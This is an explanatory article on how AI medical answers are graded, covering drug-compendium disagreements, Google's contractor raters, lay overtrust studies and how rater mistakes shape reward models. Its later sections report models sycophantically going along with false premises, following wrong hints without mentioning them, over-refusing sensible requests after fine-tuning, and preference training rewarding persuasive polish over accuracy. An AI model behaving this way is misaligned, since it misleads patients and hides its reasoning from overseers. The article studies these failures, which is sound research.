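In its *Clinical Pharmacology Compendium Revision Request* (2008), CMS applied the ten characteristics to Clinical Pharmacology and said none was optional. It accepted the compendium after examining its content and policies. CMS now recognizes five compendia for cancer drugs, according to Noridian's *Determination of Approved and Accepted Off-label Drug Indications*.

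Medicare's rules are the closest to an official standard for compendia, but they apply to decisions about paying for cancer treatments. Recognition does not mean that CMS has checked whether lisinopril causes hair loss or how often it makes patients cough. NICE, which writes treatment guidance for England, provided another outside check by accrediting the editorial processes of both the BNF and Micromedex, but it closed its accreditation program in 2024.

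### Published support for Lexicomp's side effects

Hunter, Lee and Persaud (2018), in *A comparison of the content and primary literature support*, compared Lexicomp with Wikipedia on five common medicines, using pages saved in August 2016. Lexicomp covered 76 of 80 categories of information, such as dosing for children or use in pregnancy, compared with 34 for Wikipedia.

The team then looked at adverse reactions that only one of the two sources listed, 302 in Lexicomp and 7 in Wikipedia. An information specialist searched two literature databases, and a medical student looked through the results for a study that linked the drug to the reaction, stopping at the first one. Published studies supported all 7 of Wikipedia's reactions and 191 of Lexicomp's 302, or 63%. Lexicomp's entries gave a citation for only 4 of the 302.

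| Medicine | Reactions only in Lexicomp | With a supporting study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Atorvastatin | 58 | 46 | 79% |
| Pantoprazole | 145 | 65 | 45% |
| Aspirin | 59 | 50 | 85% |
| Metformin | 19 | 16 | 84% |

Pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, accounts for most of the shortfall. Without it, the share with support rises to 80%. The study also left out reactions that both sources listed, which are probably better established, so 63% is too low an estimate for Lexicomp's whole list. But a single supporting article is a weak standard of support. Wikipedia's perfect score means little because it rests on only seven reactions, and a short list tends to contain the best-known ones.

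Hunter and colleagues checked the 102 unsupported reactions for the four medicines other than aspirin. FDA labels listed 17 of them, and the FDA's database of spontaneous reports contained 92, though spontaneous reports are weak support. Lexicomp told the team that its unreferenced content came from prescribing information and that it was working on better referencing. Some of the reactions missing from FDA labels may have come from Canadian and manufacturers' documents, which Lexicomp also uses but the team did not check.

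Lexicomp may have improved since. McConachie, Berri and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of adverse drug reaction formatting in drug information mobile phone applications*, found references for adverse reactions in all 20 Lexicomp entries they checked in late 2020. But an entry with references can still list many unreferenced reactions.

### Disagreement about interactions

An interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) used data from 2018 and 2019 to compare every pair of drugs listed as interacting in the BNF, Micromedex and the Thesaurus, the official French list. Together the three listed 121,351 pairs, but only 6,970 (5.7%) appeared in all three, and 78% appeared in just one.

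Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the BNF and the Thesaurus cover mainly drugs licensed in their own countries. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the 690 ingredients with interactions in all three compendia. Agreement rose to only 15.6%, and more than half of the pairs still appeared in only one compendium.

| Compendium | Interacting pairs | Share of the 6,970 common pairs rated critical | Rating for paroxetine with tramadol |
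|---|---|---|---|
| BNF | 51,481 | 43% | Severe |
| Thesaurus | 38,037 | 52% | Take into consideration |
| Micromedex | 65,446 | 82% | Major |

The BNF, the Thesaurus and Micromedex all rated the same pair as critical in only a quarter of the common cases, partly because their scales measure different things. The BNF's levels are based on how bad the outcome could be, while the Thesaurus's levels are based on what the prescriber should do. The researchers also counted the top two levels as critical in the Thesaurus and Micromedex but only the top one in the BNF.

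Different scales can't fully explain the ratings for taking paroxetine, an antidepressant, with tramadol, a painkiller. Paroxetine blocks an enzyme that converts tramadol into its more active form, so tramadol may work less well. The combination also increases the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous excess of serotonin activity. The Thesaurus gave this pair its lowest rating in 2019 and raised it to "not recommended" in 2020.

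The evidence ratings agreed even less. The BNF rated the evidence for only 31% of its pairs. Kontsioti and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pairs in both categories by the number in at least one, so that 1 means identical lists. The highest score between any BNF category and any Micromedex category was 0.047, for the BNF's "study" and Micromedex's "theoretical". The BNF uses "theoretical" when its editors predict an interaction from pharmacology, while Micromedex uses it when the documentation strongly suggests an interaction but well-controlled studies are lacking. A program that matched the two labels by name would treat different kinds of evidence as the same.

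### Frequency, severity and the missing placebo group

Even compendia that list the same side effect can give readers different impressions of it. In 2019, McConachie and colleagues examined how seven databases presented adverse reactions to 20 common medicines, including lisinopril. These are the results for five of them, as shares of the 20 entries:

| Database | Frequencies as numbers | Placebo rates | Severity | References | Average words |
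|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micromedex (short version) | 85% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 77 |
| Micromedex In-Depth Answers | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 6,883 |
| Lexicomp | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 234 |
| Clinical Pharmacology | 95% | 30% | 5% | 100% | 1,660 |
| Epocrates | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 |

Most of these entries omit the comparison with placebo. A grader using the short version of Micromedex could confirm that a chatbot gave the listed rate of headache, but couldn't tell whether the drug causes more headaches than a placebo. The comparison was even rarer in phone apps. Of the seven that the same group checked in 2020, only Lexicomp's included placebo rates, in 30% of entries. The Epocrates app called any reaction "common" if it affected more than 3% of patients.

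The way drug information is presented can change what professionals conclude from it. In an experiment reported in *Adverse drug reactions in drug information databases* (McConachie, Giuliano and colleagues, 2020), pharmacists and pharmacy students judged three patient cases using information in randomly assigned formats. Those given information from Micromedex In-Depth Answers were more likely to blame the drug than those given information from Lexicomp or Epocrates. Two raters can therefore disagree about a chatbot answer because their employers subscribe to different databases.

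### Why the lists are so long

Publishers offer little explanation for their long lists of side effects, other than that they rely on labels. A compendium that starts from the manufacturer's label adopts its low threshold for listing a reaction. Hunter and colleagues suggest that Lexicomp may deliberately aim to include every potential reaction, which makes sense for a pharmacist trying to explain a patient's unusual symptom. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may include too much because they fear legal consequences if they omit an interaction. Neither study tested its explanation.

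Merative argues for shorter lists, at least of drug interactions. Hospital software uses these lists to warn prescribers, and Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy* cites a study in which physicians overrode 95% of the warnings. An important warning is easy to miss among so many trivial ones. Under the policy, editors include contraindicated combinations and interactions with adequate human evidence, such as a study of at least six people or a case report that scores "probable" on a causality scale. They exclude interactions known only from animals or test tubes.

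This version of the policy dates from December 2023, so the 2018 data may not describe the current list. In those data, Micromedex had the most pairs of the three compendia, and its editors rated the documentation for 20% of them as poor.

### Using a compendium as the answer key

Among the ingredients that all three compendia shared, the Thesaurus contained only 43% of the BNF's interactions. If a company gave a model grader only the Thesaurus and told it to mark any unlisted interaction as an error, a chatbot that copied those interactions from the BNF would lose marks on 57% of them. If the score also served as a training reward, the model would learn to leave out warnings that British prescribers receive.

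The grader would make the opposite error by accepting whatever the compendium lists. A chatbot could then receive full marks for presenting one of pantoprazole's 80 unsupported reactions as an established side effect.

Gaps seem to be a much bigger problem than mistakes. *The Gap in Electronic Drug Information Resources* (Rambaran, Huynh and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that put 147 questions about infectious diseases to 14 databases. The databases answered between 41% and 82% of the questions, but only 1.8% of all results were wrong. A compendium is therefore better for confirming a claim than for refuting one. If the entry gives a different starting dose from the chatbot, the chatbot is probably wrong, but if the entry does not mention a side effect, the grader needs to look elsewhere.

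That is the main argument for checking two sources, which Rambaran and colleagues and both formatting studies recommend to health professionals. A second source can fill gaps in the first, and a grader who finds a conflict between them knows to look more closely at the question. But two compendia that took a side effect from the same label provide only one piece of evidence. For a doubtful side effect, checking a compendium and the trial data would be better than checking two compendia.

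The grader also needs a rule for when its two sources conflict. Requiring both to list an interaction would discard many real ones, and accepting either would let in the weakest entries of both. Medicare handles a similar problem with cancer treatments. When Clinical Pharmacology lists a treatment as "inconclusive", CMS treats it as neither accepted nor rejected, and its contractors must consider the published studies. A model grader could likewise send unresolved claims to a pharmacist instead of marking them right or wrong.

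An answer key should record the date and edition of each source. A key built from the 2019 Thesaurus would still give paroxetine with tramadol the lowest rating. Answer keys also need material that compendia may lack, because their publishers write mainly for professionals. The BNF's website describes its prescribing information as unsuitable for patients or the general public. A patient who reads that a drug can cause angioedema needs instructions that a prescriber already knows. A grader who only matches names of side effects would not notice if those instructions were missing.

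## Google's contractors and the three-minute rating

Unlike the BNF's editors, contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini) in 2023 sometimes had only three minutes and a web search to rate an answer. Alba (2023) interviewed six of them and read their internal instructions for the Bloomberg article *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. The raters worked for outside companies, including Appen and Accenture, and some earned as little as $14 an hour, or 70 cents for a three-minute rating.

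The raters had no specific expertise in many of the subjects they rated, which ranged from state laws to medication doses. They judged helpfulness using "six-point guidelines" that included specificity, freshness and coherence. (These were apparently six criteria rather than a scale from one to six. Google described the scale only as "sliding".) Raters also had to make sure that answers contained nothing harmful, inaccurate or misleading. They could judge whether an answer was misleading from their "current knowledge or quick web search", and they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check" when assessing helpfulness.

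Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* quotes the instruction without the words about helpfulness. Those words matter because Google did not excuse raters from checking facts in all tasks, and in some they had to decide whether an answer contained verifiable evidence. But under these guidelines, raters could judge helpfulness after a quick search, even though a wrong dose is misleading however well written the answer is.

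The guidelines also allowed for small mistakes, such as an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. That is reasonable for a film, but a rater needs to know the subject to tell which errors are minor. A rater might also think it minor to start lisinopril at 10 mg instead of 5 mg, but that error matters far more than a film's date if the patient is on a diuretic.

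Three minutes was not unusually short. The physicians in the study by Lyu and colleagues probably spent less time on each reading, though they had medical training. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarizes an Insider report on Google raters who chose the better of two chatbot answers within limits of 60 seconds to several minutes. Some said they guessed on technical topics, and one described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

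### Checking a lisinopril dose

One example in the Bard instructions concerned evidence that a rater could use to determine the right doses of lisinopril. Popular Science, drawing on Alba's report, makes the stronger claim that raters had to judge whether Bard's own dose recommendations were helpful and true. It also describes an evidence task in which raters received a question, the model's answer and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned raters that such text often misrepresented the evidence or added to it. The lisinopril example may have been one of these evidence tasks, which would have made it easier.

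Suppose the answer was "The usual starting dose of lisinopril for high blood pressure is 10 mg once a day, and your doctor may raise it to 40 mg." Reading the question and answer might take 20 seconds, and searching and looking at one or two results might take another minute. The rater would then have about 100 seconds to judge everything else and fill in the form.

| What the rater might check | Could a lay rater do it in three minutes? |
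|---|---|
| Whether 10 mg is the usual adult starting dose | Yes, with one search |
| Whether the dose is ten times too high | Yes, if the rater searches at all |
| Whether a supplied source contains the same number | Yes, if the source is short |
| Whether the answer omits the lower doses for patients on diuretics or dialysis | Only if the rater knows to look or happens to see them |
| Whether the answer should warn about pregnancy | Only if the rater knows to look or happens to see the warning |
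| Whether the source is up to date | Sometimes, if it shows a date |
| Whether the dose suits the person asking | No, because it depends on their kidneys and other medicines |

A lay rater could therefore catch a gross error, but subtler errors are harder to catch because the label lists several doses. If the answer gave 20 mg as the starting dose, a hurried rater could search for "lisinopril 20 mg", find it in the usual range and approve twice the recommended starting dose.

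A rater given a source would only have to compare the answer with it. This is a fair test of whether the model copied its evidence correctly. But an answer can match its source and still leave out the dialysis dose, and the source itself can be outdated.

According to Alba, raters could communicate with Google only by leaving a comment on each task, and they didn't know where their feedback went. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He also said an automated system flagged raters who took too long, which Google disputed.

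### The rule against skipping

Contractors at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, rated Gemini's answers. Their guidelines originally told them to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or math. In December 2024 GlobalLogic relayed a change from Google, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters instead had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

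Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that raters could no longer skip a task unless the prompt or answer was missing, or it contained harmful content that they needed to sign a consent form to rate. Under the old rule, a rater with no scientific background could have skipped a specialized cardiology question. One contractor objected that the point of skipping "was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". It is unclear whether skipped prompts did go to someone better.

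Google replied that raters do many kinds of work and give valuable feedback on style and format as well as content. It told Engadget that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate are a "helpful data point" for measuring how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new rule would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only the parts they understand. For example, a rater who knows nothing about cardiology can still notice a badly formatted list. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that tests whether answers are faithful to material supplied with the question.

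Much of this is reasonable. Patients need readable answers, and people without medical training are good judges of what they can read. If raters skip every difficult prompt, Google learns little about how Gemini writes on difficult subjects. A partial rating with a note can be more useful than no rating.

The word "directly" does not exclude indirect effects. In preference training, ratings affect the language model through a reward model, which could be called indirect. Ratings that Google uses only for measurement can still influence which version it releases. In 2023 Google similarly told Bloomberg that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", but also said it used a sliding scale to get "more precise feedback to improve these models". Its replies were about ratings, but some raters also rewrote the answers. Companies commonly train models on rewritten answers, so a wrong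 dose in one could have a more direct effect than a wrong score.

### What an average can show

Google's argument about aggregates works if raters' mistakes cancel out. Suppose Google compares two versions of Gemini on the lisinopril question. Version A includes the lower starting doses for patients on diuretics or dialysis, while version B omits them but reads more smoothly. Of 1,000 raters, 100 know why the lower doses matter, and all of them choose A. If the other 900 split evenly, the informed raters decide the result, and A wins by 550 votes to 450.

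But if 60% of the 900 prefer the smoother answer, version B wins by 540 to 460. If raters were evenly split, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so the result would look convincing. With 10,000 ratings in the same proportions, it would look even more convincing, but B would be no safer. With this preference for style, A wins only if more than a sixth of the raters understand the doses.

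Experiments are needed to measure how far lay raters lean towards style. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, physicians agreed more often than chance with preferences that came mostly from lay raters. Lay choices therefore seem to contain some medical information, but we can't tell from that result which mistakes lay people tend to share.

The notes could solve much of the problem. If Google ignored the content scores of everyone who added a note, the 100 informed raters would decide the medical question, and Google could still use the other 900 ratings to judge style. Under the old rule, Google lost those 900 ratings altogether. But the notes would help only if raters recognized what they didn't understand, and someone who has just found "10 mg" in a search result has little reason to add a note.

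Another solution is to give lay raters and clinicians different questions, so that no rater has to decide which parts of an answer they understand. Slides on the FDA website describe a scheme in which clinicians judge whether an answer contains something it shouldn't or omits something it should include. Lay raters judge only how helpful the answer is and how well it addresses the question's intent.

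### Later reports on deadlines and health tasks

Time pressure was still a common complaint in 2025. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July of that year. Of these, 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of that group said it was often too short for accurate work. About 46% said that, at least several times a week, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey probably overrepresents unhappy workers, since it spread through social media and worker networks and the union was trying to organize them. It also covered 28 employers, not just Google's suppliers.

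In the interviews, one contractor on Google's projects described having five minutes per task and spending all day checking facts. Andrew Lauzon, who rated answers at GlobalLogic, said in a video interview that raters who didn't know something were supposed to "just ask Gemini" and move on. If Gemini gets a lisinopril dose wrong, asking Gemini again may well produce the same wrong dose, and the rater would take this as confirmation.

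Another evaluator, who worked for a GlobalLogic subcontractor, described rating an answer about tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. The model had suggested that ginkgo, a herbal supplement, could control the disorder, which the evaluator called "completely false". The survey report cites no evidence for that verdict, which is also a medical claim. Checking it would mean looking for trials of ginkgo in patients with tardive dyskinesia, which is hard to do in five minutes.

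Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarizes a 2025 Guardian report, describes a rater who felt pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined a patient sitting in a car, searching for the information she was editing. Google replied much as it had before, saying that raters help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

Some raters were highly educated, though not necessarily in medicine. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic paid generalists from $16 an hour and "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, $20 or more for the same kind of work. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in areas of biology, but that people without advanced degrees were now doing the same tasks. Expertise in biology does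 little to improve ratings on unrelated subjects, such as state laws.

### Layoffs and the dispute over who is responsible

GlobalLogic's group of raters shrank from about 1,800 people in February 2025 to about 1,400 by May. In February, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint alleging that the company had illegally restricted discussion of pay and fired a rater, Ricardo Levario, for raising the subject. Google responded that the workers were Hitachi's employees, according to Eidelson's *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (2025). Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic stopped its content moderators from asking each other too many questions, while expecting them to be 97% accurate. According to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products said they had lost their jobs without warning in August. Workers alleged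 that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions.

These disputes affect medical checking because it is unclear who is responsible for giving raters enough time. Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that its suppliers determine working conditions, including "hours and tasks assigned". In April 2026 the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google and Accenture must bargain as joint employers with a union of writers and design analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google can contest the ruling in court. The ruling covers a different group of workers, so it does not decide who is responsible for GlobalLogic's raters.

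### Specialist panels and yes-or-no questions

Google has also paid for much more careful checking. The National Academy of Medicine's *Validating Health Information Provided by GenAI* describes a panel of nine nutrition experts reviewing answers to 100 common nutrition questions, some from a Gemini-based model and some from people. At least two panelists independently rate each answer for accuracy, safety, completeness and overall quality, without knowing where it came from. Google contributed $140,000 for staff support and a publication. The panelists are unpaid, and two of them disclosed ties to food industry groups.

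The completeness score covers the clinical implications of missing content, which a quick search is unlikely to reveal. Google plans to use the panel's feedback to refine its research on the model. But even without paying the experts, Google spent $1,400 per question on the project, so it is unlikely to review answers this way routinely.

A faster approach, described in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), is a Google method that replaces broad scores with yes-or-no questions tailored to each query. It cut evaluation time by more than half and improved agreement between raters, according to *Google launches LLM evaluation tool for health data* in Becker's Hospital Review. Google tested it on diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity. For lisinopril, one question might be "Does the answer give a lower starting dose for patients on a diuretic?"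 A lay rater could answer that in seconds. Someone who knows the drug's label would still have to write the question, because raters could agree on the answer even if the question left out a relevant factor such as dialysis.

### What Google has not disclosed

Google had thousands of raters for its search and AI results in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026). The exact number is not public, but a union organizer told Fraizer in 2025 that there might be as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

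In the replies quoted above, Google did not say how many raters have medical training, how many health answers they rate, or how long they now have for each one. It also did not explain what it does with the notes from raters who lack expertise. If it filters out those raters' content scores, the 2024 rule may have done little harm to medical accuracy. If it averages all the scores, a dose that looks right to most raters can score well even when the few who understand it object.

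## What happens when wrong medical answers are approved

Averaging many ratings helps only if enough raters notice a medical error and the others don't lean towards the wrong answer. Experiments with lay readers give reasons to doubt both conditions. If a company trains a model on such ratings, the model will probably repeat a mistake about a medicine. In some experiments, deliberately training models on wrong medical answers also caused bad behavior unrelated to medicine.

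### What lay readers miss

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how lay people judge accurate and inaccurate medical answers. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The team took 150 patient questions, with doctors' answers, from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3, which is much older than OpenAI's current models, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if it received no "no" verdicts and at most two "maybe" verdicts, and as low accuracy if most verdicts were "maybe" or "no". By this standard, 44% of the AI answers were low accuracy.

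The team ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten questions with answers drawn at random from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They guessed correctly for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, which is close to chance. They rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

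In the second experiment, participants judged the answers without knowing who had written them:

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

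The low-accuracy answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on every measure, although only their lead in ease of understanding was statistically significant. One person asked whether medical marijuana interacts with a pacemaker, lisinopril or a second blood pressure drug. The doctor objected that pacemakers do not "perform" heartbeats and then wrote, in clipped sentences, that no trial data existed. GPT-3 wrote smoothly that research was limited and that people should ask a healthcare provider. A lay reader could easily prefer GPT-3's answer without learning anything from it, which may explain the results.

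The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctors' answers may not have been very good. Six other physicians rated both sets of answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. "Low accuracy" also includes answers that one physician accepted and three were unsure about, so some low-accuracy answers may have been harmless.

Whether lay people can tell the two groups of AI answers apart matters more for training. Participants rejected 5% of the high-accuracy answers as invalid and 13% of the low-accuracy ones. If they would have rejected 5% of any set of answers, they noticed a problem in only about 8% of the low-accuracy answers. This is a rough estimate, and raters who compare two answers side by side may do better, but it is far below the detection rate that safe training would need.

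The study also gives a reason to hide the source of an answer from raters. In the third experiment, participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when the label named a doctor as the author, but the label did not increase trust in low-accuracy answers. Among physicians, the three who knew which answers came from an AI rated those answers as less accurate, weaker and less complete than the doctors' answers, but the six who didn't know did not. The two groups were different people, which may explain part of the gap.

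Newer models write much better than GPT-3. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 30 questions that people had posted on a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. A company that collected only the lay ratings would learn whether people trusted an answer, but not whether it was right.

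### How a confident tone hides errors

Raters who can't check a fact may fall back on how the answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides rather than medical answers. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusal to answer. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. In a first set of 900 texts, refusals lowered the quality score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed less often about factual errors than about refusals, presumably because a refusal is obvious and checking a fact takes work.

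For a second set of 1,500 texts, the researchers varied the tone. Hidden instructions told some models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers even thought that the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts in a normal tone, while the researchers found fewer. (The cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong.)

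Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect). This may be partly because good texts sound assertive. The experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence that tone itself misleads people, because the researchers changed the tone deliberately. Its main weakness is that the researchers supplied the correct verdicts themselves, knowing what they were looking for.

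Another result helps explain the effect. When the researchers showed crowdworkers a text that answered a different request, the crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. A poor overall impression seems to lower people's ratings of particular facts, and a good impression probably raises them.

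In medicine, the cautious answer is often more accurate. A good answer about lisinopril explains that the starting dose depends on the patient's kidney function and other medicines, while a worse one gives only the figure 10 mg. A rater who takes confidence as a sign of knowledge would choose the worse answer.

Neither study tested what happens under a deadline such as the one Google's contractors had. It seems likely that less time makes raters rely more on tone, but these experiments can't show by how much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the more general argument that a bias tied to a rater's state at the time can enter the reward model, and that training can then amplify it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.)

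### From missed errors to rewards

A small calculation shows how good raters have to be. Suppose a rater compares two answers about lisinopril. One is correct and includes the lower starting dose for patients on a diuretic. The other gives 10 mg for everyone but is more polished. The rater spots the error with probability d, and then always prefers the correct answer. A rater who misses the error picks the wrong answer with probability p. The wrong answer therefore wins this share of comparisons:

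(1 − d) × p

Suppose raters always reject a polished but wrong answer when they spot the error, and choose it 70% of the time when they miss it. If hurried raters spot the error 20% of the time, the wrong answer wins 56% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7). If careful raters with the drug label open spot it 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins 28% (0.4 × 0.7).

A reward model turns these shares into scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the gap between two rewards equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other:

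reward of wrong answer − reward of correct answer = ln(share won by wrong answer / share won by correct answer)

With hurried raters, the reward gap is ln(0.56 / 0.44), or +0.24, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. With careful raters, it is ln(0.28 / 0.72), or −0.94, so the correct answer does. If raters noticed the error only 8% of the time, a rough estimate from Shekar and colleagues' data, the wrong answer would win 64% of comparisons and lead by 0.59.

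The two answers earn the same reward when (1 − d) × p is exactly one half, which gives d = 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.7, the break-even point is about 0.29. Raters can therefore miss the error 70% of the time and still teach the model the right dose, if only just. The threshold rises with the appeal of the wrong answer:

| Chance of picking the wrong answer after missing the error | Share of errors raters must spot |
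|---|---|
| 50% | Any share above 0% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

A company that can't improve its raters' medical knowledge could instead make the two answers equally polished before showing them to raters. At p = 0.5, even a few informed raters would be enough.

### Why more raters may not help

Extra ratings don't cancel out a preference that most raters share, as the example of the two Gemini versions showed. These are the chances that a majority of raters prefers the wrong answer when p is 0.7 and each rater decides independently:

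| Number of raters | Each spots the error 20% of the time | Each spots the error 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 59% | 19% |
| 101 | 89% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

A majority vote can correct random error if there are enough raters. Suppose each rater spots the error only 10% of the time and otherwise picks between two answers at random. A single rater then picks the wrong answer 45% of the time, a majority of 101 raters does so about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never does. The random guesses tend to cancel out, so the few raters who spot the error usually decide the vote.

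*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar point with a more general model. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the paper's analysis, bias among raters creates a reward gap in favor of agreement even without the noise that comes from having a limited number of ratings. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user can create this gap. Likewise, in the lisinopril example, comparing two answers that both omit the lower dose would not teach the model to include it.

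Training can then turn a small reward gap between the wrong and correct answers into a large difference in how often the model gives them. If training found the optimal balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model, it would multiply the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model gave the two answers equally often and hurried raters created a gap of +0.24. With β at 1, the trained model would give the wrong answer 56% of the time, just as often as the raters preferred it. With β at 0.1, it would do so 92% of the time. The careful raters' gap of −0.94, also with β at 0.1, would make the wrong answer appear less than once in 10,000 attempts.

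Real training rarely reaches this exact balance, and the calculation leaves out other factors. A rater who spots the error may still choose the polished answer because the error seems minor, which would raise the break-even point. The reward model may also learn to reward polish in general, including on questions where raters would have spotted the error. Preference training can therefore make a model better at persuading hurried raters without making it more accurate.

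### Agreeing that a drug is safer than itself

Zestril is a brand of lisinopril, so a request to explain why Zestril is safer than lisinopril makes no sense. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests of this kind about 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name. The models matched the names almost perfectly when asked directly, but GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 went along with all 50 requests. A small Llama 3 model from Meta went along with 47, and a larger one did best, rejecting 21.

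The models often did better with different instructions. When the researchers told them they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When the researchers also reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs, both rejected 47 and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. Much of the failure therefore did not come from a lack of medical knowledge. Tests of drug names can miss this problem, because a model can score well on them and still write a confident comparison that treats two names for the same drug as different drugs.

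Chen and colleagues blame training that puts helpfulness ahead of accuracy. This is plausible because a rater who didn't know that Zestril contains lisinopril would probably prefer a fluent comparison to a refusal, and training would then reinforce that preference through the arithmetic above. But the team tested only finished models and didn't compare versions with and without preference training, so the experiment demonstrates the behavior without establishing its cause.

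The researchers fine-tuned two models, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 300 illogical drug requests with clear refusals. They then tested the models on cancer drugs that were not among the examples. GPT-4o mini went from rejecting 12% of the illogical requests to 100%, and the small Llama model went from 30% to 99%. Both also improved on similar requests about singers, writers and places. However, after fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini refused 5 of 20 sensible requests and the Llama model refused 8. The researchers consider this acceptable, but a patient would find a chatbot that refused a quarter of sensible questions hard to use, though 20 requests are too few to give a precise rate.

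The five models are now old. Afolabi and colleagues tested three somewhat newer ones on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without a hint, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, ChatGPT-5 chose that answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. A stated hint on an exam is stronger pressure than a patient's mistaken belief, so these rates probably overstate how often a patient could mislead the same models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a finding that larger models resist such pressure better, but that models that write out their reasoning before answering may use it to justify the user's false belief.

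### Training on bad medical advice

The 300 refusals about drugs changed how the models answered questions about singers, so training on a narrow subject can have wide effects. Researchers have since found that these effects can also be harmful. In the fine-tuning experiments described below, they deliberately put wrong or harmful answers into the training data, often in large proportions, so none of the results comes from ordinary rating errors.

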